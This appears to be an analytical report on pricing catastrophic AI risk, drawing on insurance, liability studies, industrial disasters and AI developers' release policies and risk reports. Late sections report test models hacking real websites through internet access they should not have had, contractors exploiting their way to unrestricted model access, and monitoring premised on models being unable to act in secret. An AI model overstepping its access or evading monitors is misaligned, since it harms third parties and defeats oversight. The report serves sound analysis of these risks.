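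Insurers have done much worse with dangers they weren't considering. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, they usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. The price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold.

Life insurers had modeled pandemics for years and coped fairly well with COVID-19. Property insurers lost heavily on policies that pay businesses when they have to close, partly because courts ruled that some exclusions didn't cover the pandemic.

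Cyber insurers paid about $3 billion for the NotPetya attack of 2017, but the industry's claims that year came to only 32 percent of premiums. Their losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to criminals exploiting the sudden move to remote work during the pandemic.

Trout concludes that insurers competently price dangers they have identified, even with little data, but fail badly with ones they haven't thought of. He adds that governments and other businesses missed the same dangers. But most of the successes involved policies with limits and exclusions, so his evidence supports a narrower claim. An insurer with a $2 billion limit loses the same amount whether a catastrophe costs $100 billion or $10 trillion, so its premium doesn't reflect how bad a catastrophe could get.

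Investors could set a price instead. AI Frontiers describes catastrophe bonds for AI, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices. But whoever compiled the index would set much of the price, and the bonds too would cover only a limited sum.

### Repeating the terrorism exercise for AI

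After September 11, Congress had the government share the largest terrorism losses with insurers, up to $100 billion a year. The Treasury recovers some or all of its payments afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies. This spreads the cost but gives nobody a stronger reason to prevent an attack.

The program also includes an exercise that Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) would copy for AI. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires insurers to estimate their losses from it. In the 2026 version, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. At least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond. Losses in one scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, were estimated at more than $240 billion. The program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

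Carpenter and his co-authors argue that an AI version would produce loss estimates where no past losses exist and give policymakers a list of weaknesses to fix. They also expect insurers' habits to calm exaggerated fears. They acknowledge that AI catastrophes might be global and set off further disasters, which would make them much harder to model than a plane crash. They reply that insurers already estimate damage from cyberattacks and other disasters, whether or not AI is involved, and that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in 2001.

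The exercise is cheap enough to be worth trying, but a fee depends on both the cost of an attack and its probability, and insurers estimate only the cost. In the worked example, even if they confirmed the $10 trillion cost, the fee could be anywhere from $1 billion to $98 billion, depending on whose probability the government used.

The best available arrangement may be for insurers to estimate losses, independent experts to estimate probabilities from evidence that developers must provide, and a public agency to set the fee. The agency would have to disclose how it chose among the experts, because in the example any estimate above 0.1 percent would stop an unprotected release.

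### A developer that charges itself

A developer can use the social price voluntarily. Some companies already charge their own divisions for carbon emissions. When deciding whether to release a model, an AI developer could likewise subtract the expected harm to outsiders from the value of the release.

Suppose the firm in the example is considering a smaller model that would earn it $1 billion, benefit users by $2 billion and carry the same 1 in 1,000 risk. It would release the model if it counted only its own expected loss of $0.2 billion, but not if it used an internal price of $10 billion. It should count users' benefits as well, or it would reject some releases that are good for society.

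The internal price would also change the original release. The firm would buy two rounds of safeguards for $4 billion, although they would reduce its own expected loss by only $0.15 billion. Its owners would give up the other $3.85 billion to protect other people. The law allows a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic to do this, but a rival that didn't buy the safeguards would have more money for its next model.

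Sellers reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share filing that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. The filing disclosed this risk but did not price it. An internal price would include everyone else's losses as well as investors'.

A developer could reduce the temptation to choose a convenient number by having outside experts estimate the probability of a catastrophe and by publishing the price before it knows how much the model will earn. It would also have to decide whether to pay the charge in real money, perhaps into an independent fund for safety research. Executives can ignore a charge that exists only on paper when a release looks profitable enough, but if the company has to pay it, they have a reason to keep the estimate low.

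## How firms in other industries have handled catastrophic risk

If firms neglect harm they can't pay for, a law that makes them pay for more of it should make them more careful. Economists have tested this prediction mostly with pollution in the United States, where accidents are common enough to study statistically and the law has changed in some places but not others.

### Bonds for Texas oil wells

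The operator of an exhausted oil well is supposed to plug it so that oil and gas don't leak into groundwater. Plugging costs money and earns nothing, so a small operator may do better by going bankrupt and leaving an "orphan" well to the state. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond, which pays the state if the operator fails to meet its obligations. The bond was $25,000 for an operator with ten wells or fewer.

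In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) measured the effect of the bond requirement using state records on 10,489 operators. The rule applied to each operator from its next annual license renewal, and the state assigned the renewal months, so he could compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that didn't yet. About 10 percent of operators would normally have left the industry in the year the rule took effect, and the rule raised that by 5 to 7 percentage points. According to the paper's online appendix, 28 percent of the smallest fifth of firms left that year, compared with 7 percent of the largest fifth, the usual rate for large firms.

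Operators leaving the industry abandoned 65 percent fewer wells per lease than before, and violations of water protection rules fell by 25 percent. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations fell at small drillers but not at large ones. This fits the theory, because large drillers could already pay for the damage they caused. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69 percent, or 51 percent when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout result is a weaker test of the theory, because half of the records don't reliably identify the operator and he couldn't separate small firms from large ones.

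Boomhower roughly estimates the damage from one orphan well at $120,000, nearly five times the bond for an operator with ten wells. The bond probably worked partly because an insurer had to agree to issue it. Insurers set the price according to a driller's finances and safety record, and many of the worst operators left.

Requiring bonds didn't end the problem of orphan wells. Texas now has a record backlog of more than 11,000, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). *Managing Environmental Liability* compared required bonds with actual plugging costs in 13 states and found that in 11 of them, the bonds were too small to cover the average orphan well.

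### Parent companies and their subsidiaries

A parent company rarely has to pay for harm done by a bankrupt subsidiary, but toxic waste used to be an exception in parts of the United States. Some federal appeals courts made parents pay for cleanups if they controlled the subsidiary or had the power to control it. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent is liable only if it ran the polluting plant itself or abused the corporate form. The ruling gave parents in those regions the protection that parents elsewhere already had.

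*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares plants in the two sets of regions, using data from 1994 to 2003 on 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. After the ruling, ground pollution rose 5 to 9 percent at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. At plants with publicly traded parents, it rose about 17 percent.

Akey and Appel found that the plants cut back by 15 to 17 percent on production process changes that would have reduced pollution, and found no sign that they were producing more. Pollution did not rise at plants without a parent company, which makes a regional boom or a change in local attitudes an unlikely explanation. It rose most at subsidiaries in poor financial health, where a parent's liability matters most.

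The data have weaknesses. Plants report their own emissions, and about 85 percent of the records show no ground pollution, which makes the percentages hard to convert into pounds. The ruling's effect also varied across only eleven regional courts. The pattern still matches what the theory predicts, but the effect is modest, perhaps partly because other federal rules continued to govern how working plants disposed of their waste.

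### Moving the danger to someone else

A company can also sell its hazardous operations to a firm with less to lose. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that low-revenue oil and gas wells are often transferred, and tend to go to low-revenue firms. The transferred wells produce about as much as others in later years, but their owners are less likely to plug them. Some of these sales may be efficient, since a small firm can sometimes run an old well more cheaply. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) also mentions possible cost savings, and says the study's data come from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania.

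In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for the same behavior across the US economy. They focused on workplace hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, which gives a company time to move the dangerous work elsewhere. They used a regression to study the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules changed. Their later chapter of the same title links those changes to substantial shifts in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. Legal scholars often cite their estimate that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations by about 20 percent.

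That estimate should be treated with caution because a count of new firms doesn't show why people founded them. Higher liability can change costs and prices in ways that attract small firms even if every firm can pay its debts. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of state laws that made polluters pay for cleanups regardless of fault, found that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes but hadn't necessarily grown in number. It also found that the laws made toxic releases rarer and less severe, after accounting for the possibility that pollution influenced which states passed them.

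### Two ways to insure a fuel tank

The best evidence on insurance comes from gas stations. In 1988 the federal government required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay at least $1 million per accident for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds to provide this coverage. Owners typically paid about $100 per tank each year, however old or rusty the tank was, and fuel taxes covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

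A private insurer set its yearly premium for each tank according to risk, from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a very old single-walled one. A station that replaced three 25-year-old tanks a year early saved about $3,300 in premiums and paid about $2,700 in financing costs.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks before and after the change, using records on about 236,000 tanks.

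| State | Leaks per 100 facilities per year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities per year, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (switched to private insurance) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois (kept its state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana (kept its state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell everywhere as new federal standards forced owners to replace old equipment, but they fell further in Michigan. Its annual rate dropped by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's original rate. The comparison with the two neighbors implies 3,000 to 4,000 fewer leaks over eight years, which Yin and colleagues estimate saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. Roughly half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open and leaked less. The rest came from stations that closed, because the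 ones that closed in Michigan had been especially prone to leaks.

This is good evidence of moral hazard, because owners had no real choice between the two systems. Where firms can choose, careless ones may pick the more generous cover, which makes it hard to tell whether the insurance made them careless. But only one state switched, and it started with the oldest tanks and the most leaks, so it had more room to improve. Installation dates were missing for 53 percent of tanks in Illinois and 64 percent in Indiana. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden more leaks, although heavy fines for hiding them make that unlikely. Yin and colleagues called for other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

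### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Firms don't always become careless when they have more to gain from cutting costs. As US states deregulated electricity, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which often held each plant in its own limited-liability company. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors before and after their sale with reactors that weren't sold, using measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety improved after the sales, and the plants generated more power. Hausman's summary, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), concludes more cautiously that safety didn't get worse and may have improved.

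Her explanation is that an owner selling power in a competitive market gains by avoiding incidents. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling at $40 per megawatt-hour, for example, loses $960,000 in revenue each day that a fault keeps it shut. Under the old rules, regulators often let a utility recover its costs from customers even when a reactor stood idle. The new owners also ran more reactors and may simply have been better at running them. The data contain no meltdowns. They show that the profit motive can reduce faults that interrupt production, but an owner has much less reason to act on a danger that doesn't interrupt production until the day of the disaster.

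Gormley and Matsa (2010) describe another exception in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, a study of companies whose workers had been exposed to chemicals newly identified as carcinogens. These firms tended to buy large, unrelated businesses with steady cash flows, even though limited liability should tempt a firm facing ruinous lawsuits to gamble. Shareholders did not welcome the purchases, which managers seem to have made to protect their own jobs from a bankruptcy.

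### Peer review by the nuclear industry

Nuclear operators also inspect each other's plants. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant, watching the staff work and comparing their work with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant, and chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

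In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains why competitors cooperate in this way. Another serious accident anywhere in the country could turn the public against every reactor, so each company's survival depends on the worst operator. He describes the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which regulators shut down in 1987 after finding operators asleep in the control room. INPO had criticized the plant for years. It finally told the owner's board that management was the problem, and the company's top two executives left.

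US reactors ran at less than 60 percent of capacity around 1980 and at about 90 percent by the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves some credit, but regulation also changed over those years, equipment improved, and the sales that Hausman studied took place. Rees thought that INPO depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant that ignored its peers.

Industry oversight without that kind of threat has done worse. The US chemical industry launched a safety and environmental program called Responsible Care after a 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members cut their pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. At the time, the program had no outside inspections and hadn't expelled anyone for poor performance.

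### Risks that managers round down to zero

All of these incentives depend on managers noticing the risk. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), James March and Zur Shapira drew on interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives and a survey of about 500 others in North America. Most of the executives thought of risk as the amount they could lose, not as a range of outcomes with different probabilities. They paid more attention to the size of a bad outcome than to its odds, and tended to ignore very unlikely events however serious the consequences. They also believed that a good manager could control risks, and so didn't see themselves as gamblers.

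This evidence concerns what executives said, which may differ from what they do. But surveys and experiments with ordinary people have found similar results. In the 1970s Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues surveyed about 3,000 homeowners in places prone to floods or earthquakes. Many had no insurance, even where the government subsidized it. Kunreuther's explanation was that people ignore a risk until they think its probability is above a "threshold of concern." In related experiments by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others, people bought insurance against likely small losses more readily than against unlikely large ones, even when the expected loss was the same.

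Together, the two findings suggest that a manager's response to catastrophic risk can change suddenly. A manager may ignore a catastrophe while it seems too unlikely, then give it a great deal of weight after an accident pushes its perceived probability above the threshold. Terrorism insurance followed this pattern, going from free to extremely expensive after September 11.

Kunreuther suggested describing risks over a longer period. A house with a 1 in 100 chance of flooding each year has a 22 percent chance of flooding at least once in 25 years, which sounds worth insuring against. A yearly charge for risk may also make a remote loss harder for managers to dismiss, because the charge is a certain cost that comes due every year. Premiums of this kind led gas station owners in Michigan to replace their tanks.

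### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died. A federal court later found that about 3.2 million barrels of oil had escaped into the sea.

BP had told regulators in 2009 that a spill was unlikely. While the crew was finishing the well, BP had warnings about its cement seal. An engineer at the contractor Halliburton recommended 21 devices to center the steel pipe, but BP used 6. Investigators disagreed about how much that mattered. On the last day, a pressure test indicated that oil and gas could enter the well, but the crew attributed the readings to a harmless cause. The well was weeks behind schedule and cost about $1 million a day. A presidential commission concluded that many of the decisions that increased the risk had also saved time and money.

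Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a company had to pay the full cost of cleaning up a spill but only $75 million in other damages, unless it had been grossly negligent or broken federal safety rules. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, BP promised to pay legitimate claims above the limit and set aside $20 billion for them. In 2014 a court found BP grossly negligent, so the limit would not have applied anyway. By 2018 the spill had cost BP about $65 billion, of which its partners in the well had reimbursed around $5 billion. BP could deduct much of the rest from its taxable income, which shifted part of the cost from its shareholders to taxpayers.

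BP was worth about $180 billion before the accident, nearly as much as the firm in the worked example, so it could pay for a $65 billion loss. It therefore had a strong financial reason to spend a few million dollars more on the well, and limited assets can't explain the decisions on the rig. Managers may have ignored an unlikely disaster because they were under pressure from a visible daily cost. A small driller would have gone bankrupt and left other people to bear most of the loss.

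### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake sent a tsunami about 14 meters high into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared it for a wave of about 6 meters.

In 2002, a government panel estimated a 20 percent chance of a major tsunami earthquake within 30 years along the trench off Japan's northeast coast, and about a 6 percent chance for any particular stretch of it. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers used the panel's work to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 meters at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Executives doubted the panel's method and asked an engineering society to study it further. TEPCO gave the figure to its regulator four days before the 2011 disaster.

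Japanese law did not limit TEPCO's liability for the Fukushima accident, whereas the Price-Anderson Act limits liability in the US. But Japan required TEPCO to hold only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security for the plant. In 2023 the government estimated the total cost of the accident, including dismantling the reactors, at ¥23.4 trillion, or about $160 billion. The required cover was about half a percent of that.

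The government lent TEPCO the money for compensation and in 2012 paid ¥1 trillion for control of the company. Other nuclear operators, electricity customers and taxpayers are paying part of the cost. TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their money but kept their shares, and its banks largely escaped losses. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, an amount they could never have paid. An appeals court reversed the order in 2025.

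The panel's estimate of a 6 percent chance over 30 years works out to about 0.2 percent a year. With a potential loss of ¥23.4 trillion, society's expected loss was about ¥47 billion a year. TEPCO's shares were worth about ¥3.4 trillion before the disaster, so its owners' expected loss was only about ¥7 billion a year. If a seawall that would have kept the water out cost ¥50 billion, it would have paid for itself in about a year for society and about seven years for the shareholders, ignoring interest. TEPCO's limited assets made the wall seem much less urgent, but even a selfish company that believed the panel's estimate had good reason to start building. Its executives didn't believe the estimate, and accepting it carried a further risk, since regulators might have closed the plant until the wall was finished.

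### From millions to trillions

The laws behind these cases guaranteed very different shares of the harm.

| Case | Cost of the harm | Cover the law required |
|---|---|---|
| Texas orphan well | About $120,000 | $25,000 for up to ten wells |
| Leaking fuel tank | About $125,000 on average | $1 million |
| Deepwater Horizon | About $65 billion | At most $150 million |
| Fukushima | About $160 billion | ¥120 billion (about $1.5 billion in 2011) |
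| Worked example | $10 trillion | None |

Insurance worked best where it could pay for the whole accident. A fuel tank policy covered eight times the average cleanup cost, whereas the most insurance an AI developer could probably buy would cover 0.2 percent of the harm in the example. The Texas bonds are a more hopeful precedent, because they changed what firms did while covering only part of the damage. The bonds gave underwriters a reason to turn away bad operators, but this works only if underwriters can tell which operators are bad. Tank insurers knew that old steel rusts, and the US Environmental Protection Agency counted about 6,300 new leaks a year, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

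Insurers have also tended to leave the market when pollution risks looked too large. *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance* reports that at least a dozen US insurers were selling pollution cover in 1983, backed by a pool of more than 40 companies. By the end of 1984, only about eight insurers worldwide still sold it. Most of them insured small sites such as gas stations and dry cleaners, and only two covered heavy risks such as chemical plants. The Michigan study therefore measures private insurance only where insurers were willing to stay.

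In drilling, as in AI, a good record on common accidents may reveal little about the risk of rare ones. On the day Deepwater Horizon exploded, executives from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were visiting partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work.

In these studies, firms took more care when they had to pay for more of the harm, and less when the law protected them. The studies suggest the direction of the effect on AI developers, but not its size. We can't infer from a 23 percent drop in tank leaks that the chance of a $10 trillion loss would also drop by 23 percent, because the firms, the safeguards and the share of the harm they pay for are all different.

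When the possible harm has no known limit, an industry also can't rely on correcting its incentives after its first disaster, as these industries did, because it may not survive that disaster. Utilities founded INPO after Three Mile Island, and after the BP spill, US regulators split up the agency that had overseen the well. Both disasters left enough people and money to pay for the damage and write better rules.

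## How AI developers decide on release

Regulators could close a nuclear plant or an oil well, but even under California's law, an AI developer sets its own thresholds for releasing a model. Company policy therefore largely determines which risks will stop a release.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). The policy put no number on "acceptable", but the promise applied whatever other companies did.

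The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused and the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The policy therefore separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

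The policy calls for stronger precautions when a model can do any of these things:

- give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using known chemical or biological weapons;
- replace the scarce experts needed to design new ones, with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19;
- sabotage an organization that relies on it, in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
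- automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, above all in AI itself.

Anthropic's plans can fall well short of its recommendations. For new weapons, it thinks the industry probably needs security at about the fourth of the RAND Corporation's five levels, which is meant to resist well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" standard. According to its February 2026 Risk Report, that standard doesn't cover state-sponsored programs that specifically target the company.

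Anthropic's chief executive and a staff member called the "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision. They then inform the board and the trust that can elect a majority of the directors. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its public models and its riskiest internal ones. In each report, it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and why.

The policy sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. Its capability thresholds are precautionary, while the final decision is closer to an expected-value judgment made without numbers.

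Anthropic also revised the threshold for AI research in April and July 2026, and the one for new weapons in May. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a developer would change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects developers to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it technically stayed below a threshold. He would rather they kept to their thresholds even when doing so seems pointless, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make exceptions.

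### What changes if rivals are less careful

Anthropic's policy allows the company to argue that its models add little risk, given what other developers' models already pose. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument, it has to:

- compare its abilities and safeguards with its rivals';
- explain the benefits of going ahead;
- report what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation.

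If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

These conditions make the argument harder to abuse, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to discount the benefits in the same way as the harm. In the earlier example, a rival was 90 percent likely to release a perfect substitute. A company that discounted only the harm would compare $10 billion of harm with the full $30 billion of benefits, instead of $3 billion, and release the model.

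Two further commitments cover models that cross the AI research threshold:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' safety, delaying if necessary |

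Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a developer is most tempted to justify release by pointing to its rivals. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover, but it doesn't promise to. It also says its models haven't crossed the threshold, so neither commitment applies yet.

### Other developers' frameworks

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to such harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" could open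 unprecedented routes to it, and needs safeguards during development too.

OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal group advises them, and a board committee oversees them. The framework sets no maximum probability of harm. If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

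Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". Before the company makes a model that reaches one generally available, it must write an argument that the model is safe, and an internal governance body must accept that argument. The February 2025 version said that whether Google DeepMind adopted these protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

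Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, bases its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the threshold accounts for marginal risk. The framework states that the company considers benefits as well as risks.

xAI's framework of August 2025 did contain numbers. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. Neither figure is a probability of catastrophe. If a model answered exactly 1 in 20 such requests at random, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

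Like Anthropic's, these policies are mostly precautionary in form, and each company chooses how much risk to accept. They may have changed since 2025, given that Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its latest full assessment on August 14, 2026, covering the period to July 15. The 186-page report covers automated research, chemical and biological weapons, and misaligned models, meaning models that act against what people intend. Anthropic rates each risk as "low". Mowshowitz thinks it is odd that the main analysis leaves out cyberattacks.

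For misaligned models, the report defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards. It breaks this down into the chance of misalignment, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm the safeguards would not prevent. This is the expected-value rule with a term added for safeguards, but the report mostly uses words such as "unlikely" for the terms instead of numbers.

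Much of the argument depends on the premise that the models can't plan or act in secret without leaving traces for Anthropic's monitors. Anthropic accepts in the report that if this is wrong, many of its other claims fail. It thought its arguments probably still supported February's rating of "very low", but raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of correction, but without numbers, nobody can check whether it is large enough.

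Mowshowitz is inclined to call the risk "medium", and he doesn't think the ratings have strict definitions. In the worked example, the developer should release the model if "low" means 1 in 10,000, but not if it means 1 in 100.

The report comes closer to a price for new biological weapons. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic estimates that:

- each group that might want such a weapon has a 1 to 10 percent chance of trying to make one;
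- each attempt has a 1 to 10 percent chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19;
- if one succeeds, there is a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that the weapon will be used or escape.

Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate of the total chance across all groups and cites other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. With ten groups, the total would fall in that same range.

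Anthropic expects the potential damage to be at least ten times that of COVID-19. If the damage is $100 trillion, ten times the harm in the worked example, the expected loss is $200 billion a year under the high estimate and $0.5 billion under the low one. Only part of either sum would be due to AI, and a smaller part to any one release. But a release that raised the high estimate by a tenth would add $20 billion a year to the expected loss, so whether a release worth $30 billion is justified can depend on which estimate the developer uses.

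Mowshowitz thinks several of these probabilities are too low, given the history of weapons programs and laboratory accidents. He also points out that the chance of success depends on how much help AI provides. The second objection is more useful for a release decision because the developer needs to know how much its model would change the risk, which a single estimate of the total risk can't show.

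### How Anthropic weighs the benefits

In February, Anthropic concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept the company in a position to do good. It said it would lose an opportunity that was hard to replace if it stopped being a frontier company. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic reached the same conclusion in its August assessment but warned that the conclusion could change. The benefits it listed in August include its handling of Claude Mythos Preview, its support for some safety laws, and its published safety research.

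This is a form of expected-value reasoning applied to the whole company instead of a single release. The benefit of keeping Anthropic at the frontier could justify releasing almost any model it makes, so this reasoning gives little help in choosing between a safer model and a more dangerous one. It also depends on Anthropic's opinion of its own influence, which the company can hardly judge objectively.

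The report also describes how Anthropic's models speed up AI development elsewhere, a downside that Anthropic finds difficult to analyze. Rivals copy the models' outputs, use them for research, and attract more investment once Anthropic shows what is possible. This effect could easily determine whether a release is worthwhile. In the worked example, a release that looked worthwhile became harmful once three rivals had dropped a safeguard to keep up.

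In practice, the decision to release depends mostly on the low risk ratings. Anthropic said in February that the section on benefits might become more important if risks rose. If that happens, Anthropic will need to estimate both risks and benefits much more precisely.

For a single release, Anthropic may simply compare the new model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model isn't more capable overall than Mythos Preview, and that the catastrophic risks from deploying it remain low with current safeguards. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic had given only selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, and a less capable model can carry more risk if many more people can use it.

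### When the safeguards were off

A low rating also depends on the safeguards running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had marked the contractors' traffic as internal, so its filters against biological weapons didn't check it. About 50,000 people were involved.

There is no sign that any of them was building a weapon, and Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is other mistakes like this one. He also reports that models under test had internet access they shouldn't have had on 141,006 occasions, and hacked real websites on three of those occasions. Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

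When a developer prices catastrophic risk, it should include the chance that its safeguards fail. In the worked example, a safeguard that removes 80 percent of the risk lowers the expected harm from $10 billion to $2 billion. If the safeguard were off for a tenth of the dangerous use, the expected harm would be $2.8 billion.

### Independent reviews

METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about the risk from automated research. Anthropic had rated that risk "very low" and gave METR unpublished material so it could check the claim. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support the rating. A developer pricing a release should use a higher figure for the risk when a reviewer finds its safety argument inadequate, even though that finding doesn't show that the risk is high. In August, Anthropic raised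 its rating to "low" and said it was less confident than before.

External review is still largely optional. The policy requires it only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out important information. The trust may also request a review, but according to Mowshowitz it didn't in August. Amodei has since written in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic is working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. That could be a more useful check, since they can look for problems the company hasn't written down.

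GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the safety goals in the new policy are not hard commitments, although Anthropic says that missing them would reflect poorly on the company. Anthropic has promised to report on its progress, which gives outsiders some way to hold it to these goals.

The December 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Google DeepMind had objected that an earlier edition didn't account for all of the company's safety work. The objection has some merit because the grades depend heavily on what companies publish, but the public has little other information to judge them by.

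### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's April decision to restrict Mythos Preview is the closest to a robust choice, because it kept many of the benefits and lowered the danger under any plausible estimate. Mowshowitz reports that a few contractors still found an exploit that gave them unrestricted access, although Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

By August Anthropic also had an internal system called Model 2, which it described as somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5. In a test based on the company's past research problems, Model 2 found the cause of 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic used Model 2 heavily for coding and other work but had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

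Public evidence can't show which decision rule Anthropic is following in withholding Model 2. Mowshowitz suggests that the model may be too specialized to sell or too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic may not want to help its rivals catch up. Keeping rivals from catching up would serve the company's private interest as well as safety.

An unreleased model such as Model 2 can still do useful work, sabotage research or speed up the development of its successor, though the worked example assumes otherwise. Anthropic seems to recognize this, because it tried Model 2 in a few well-controlled settings before using it more widely.

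Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. This is close to strong precaution, since the model had to wait until the company had evidence against the danger. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

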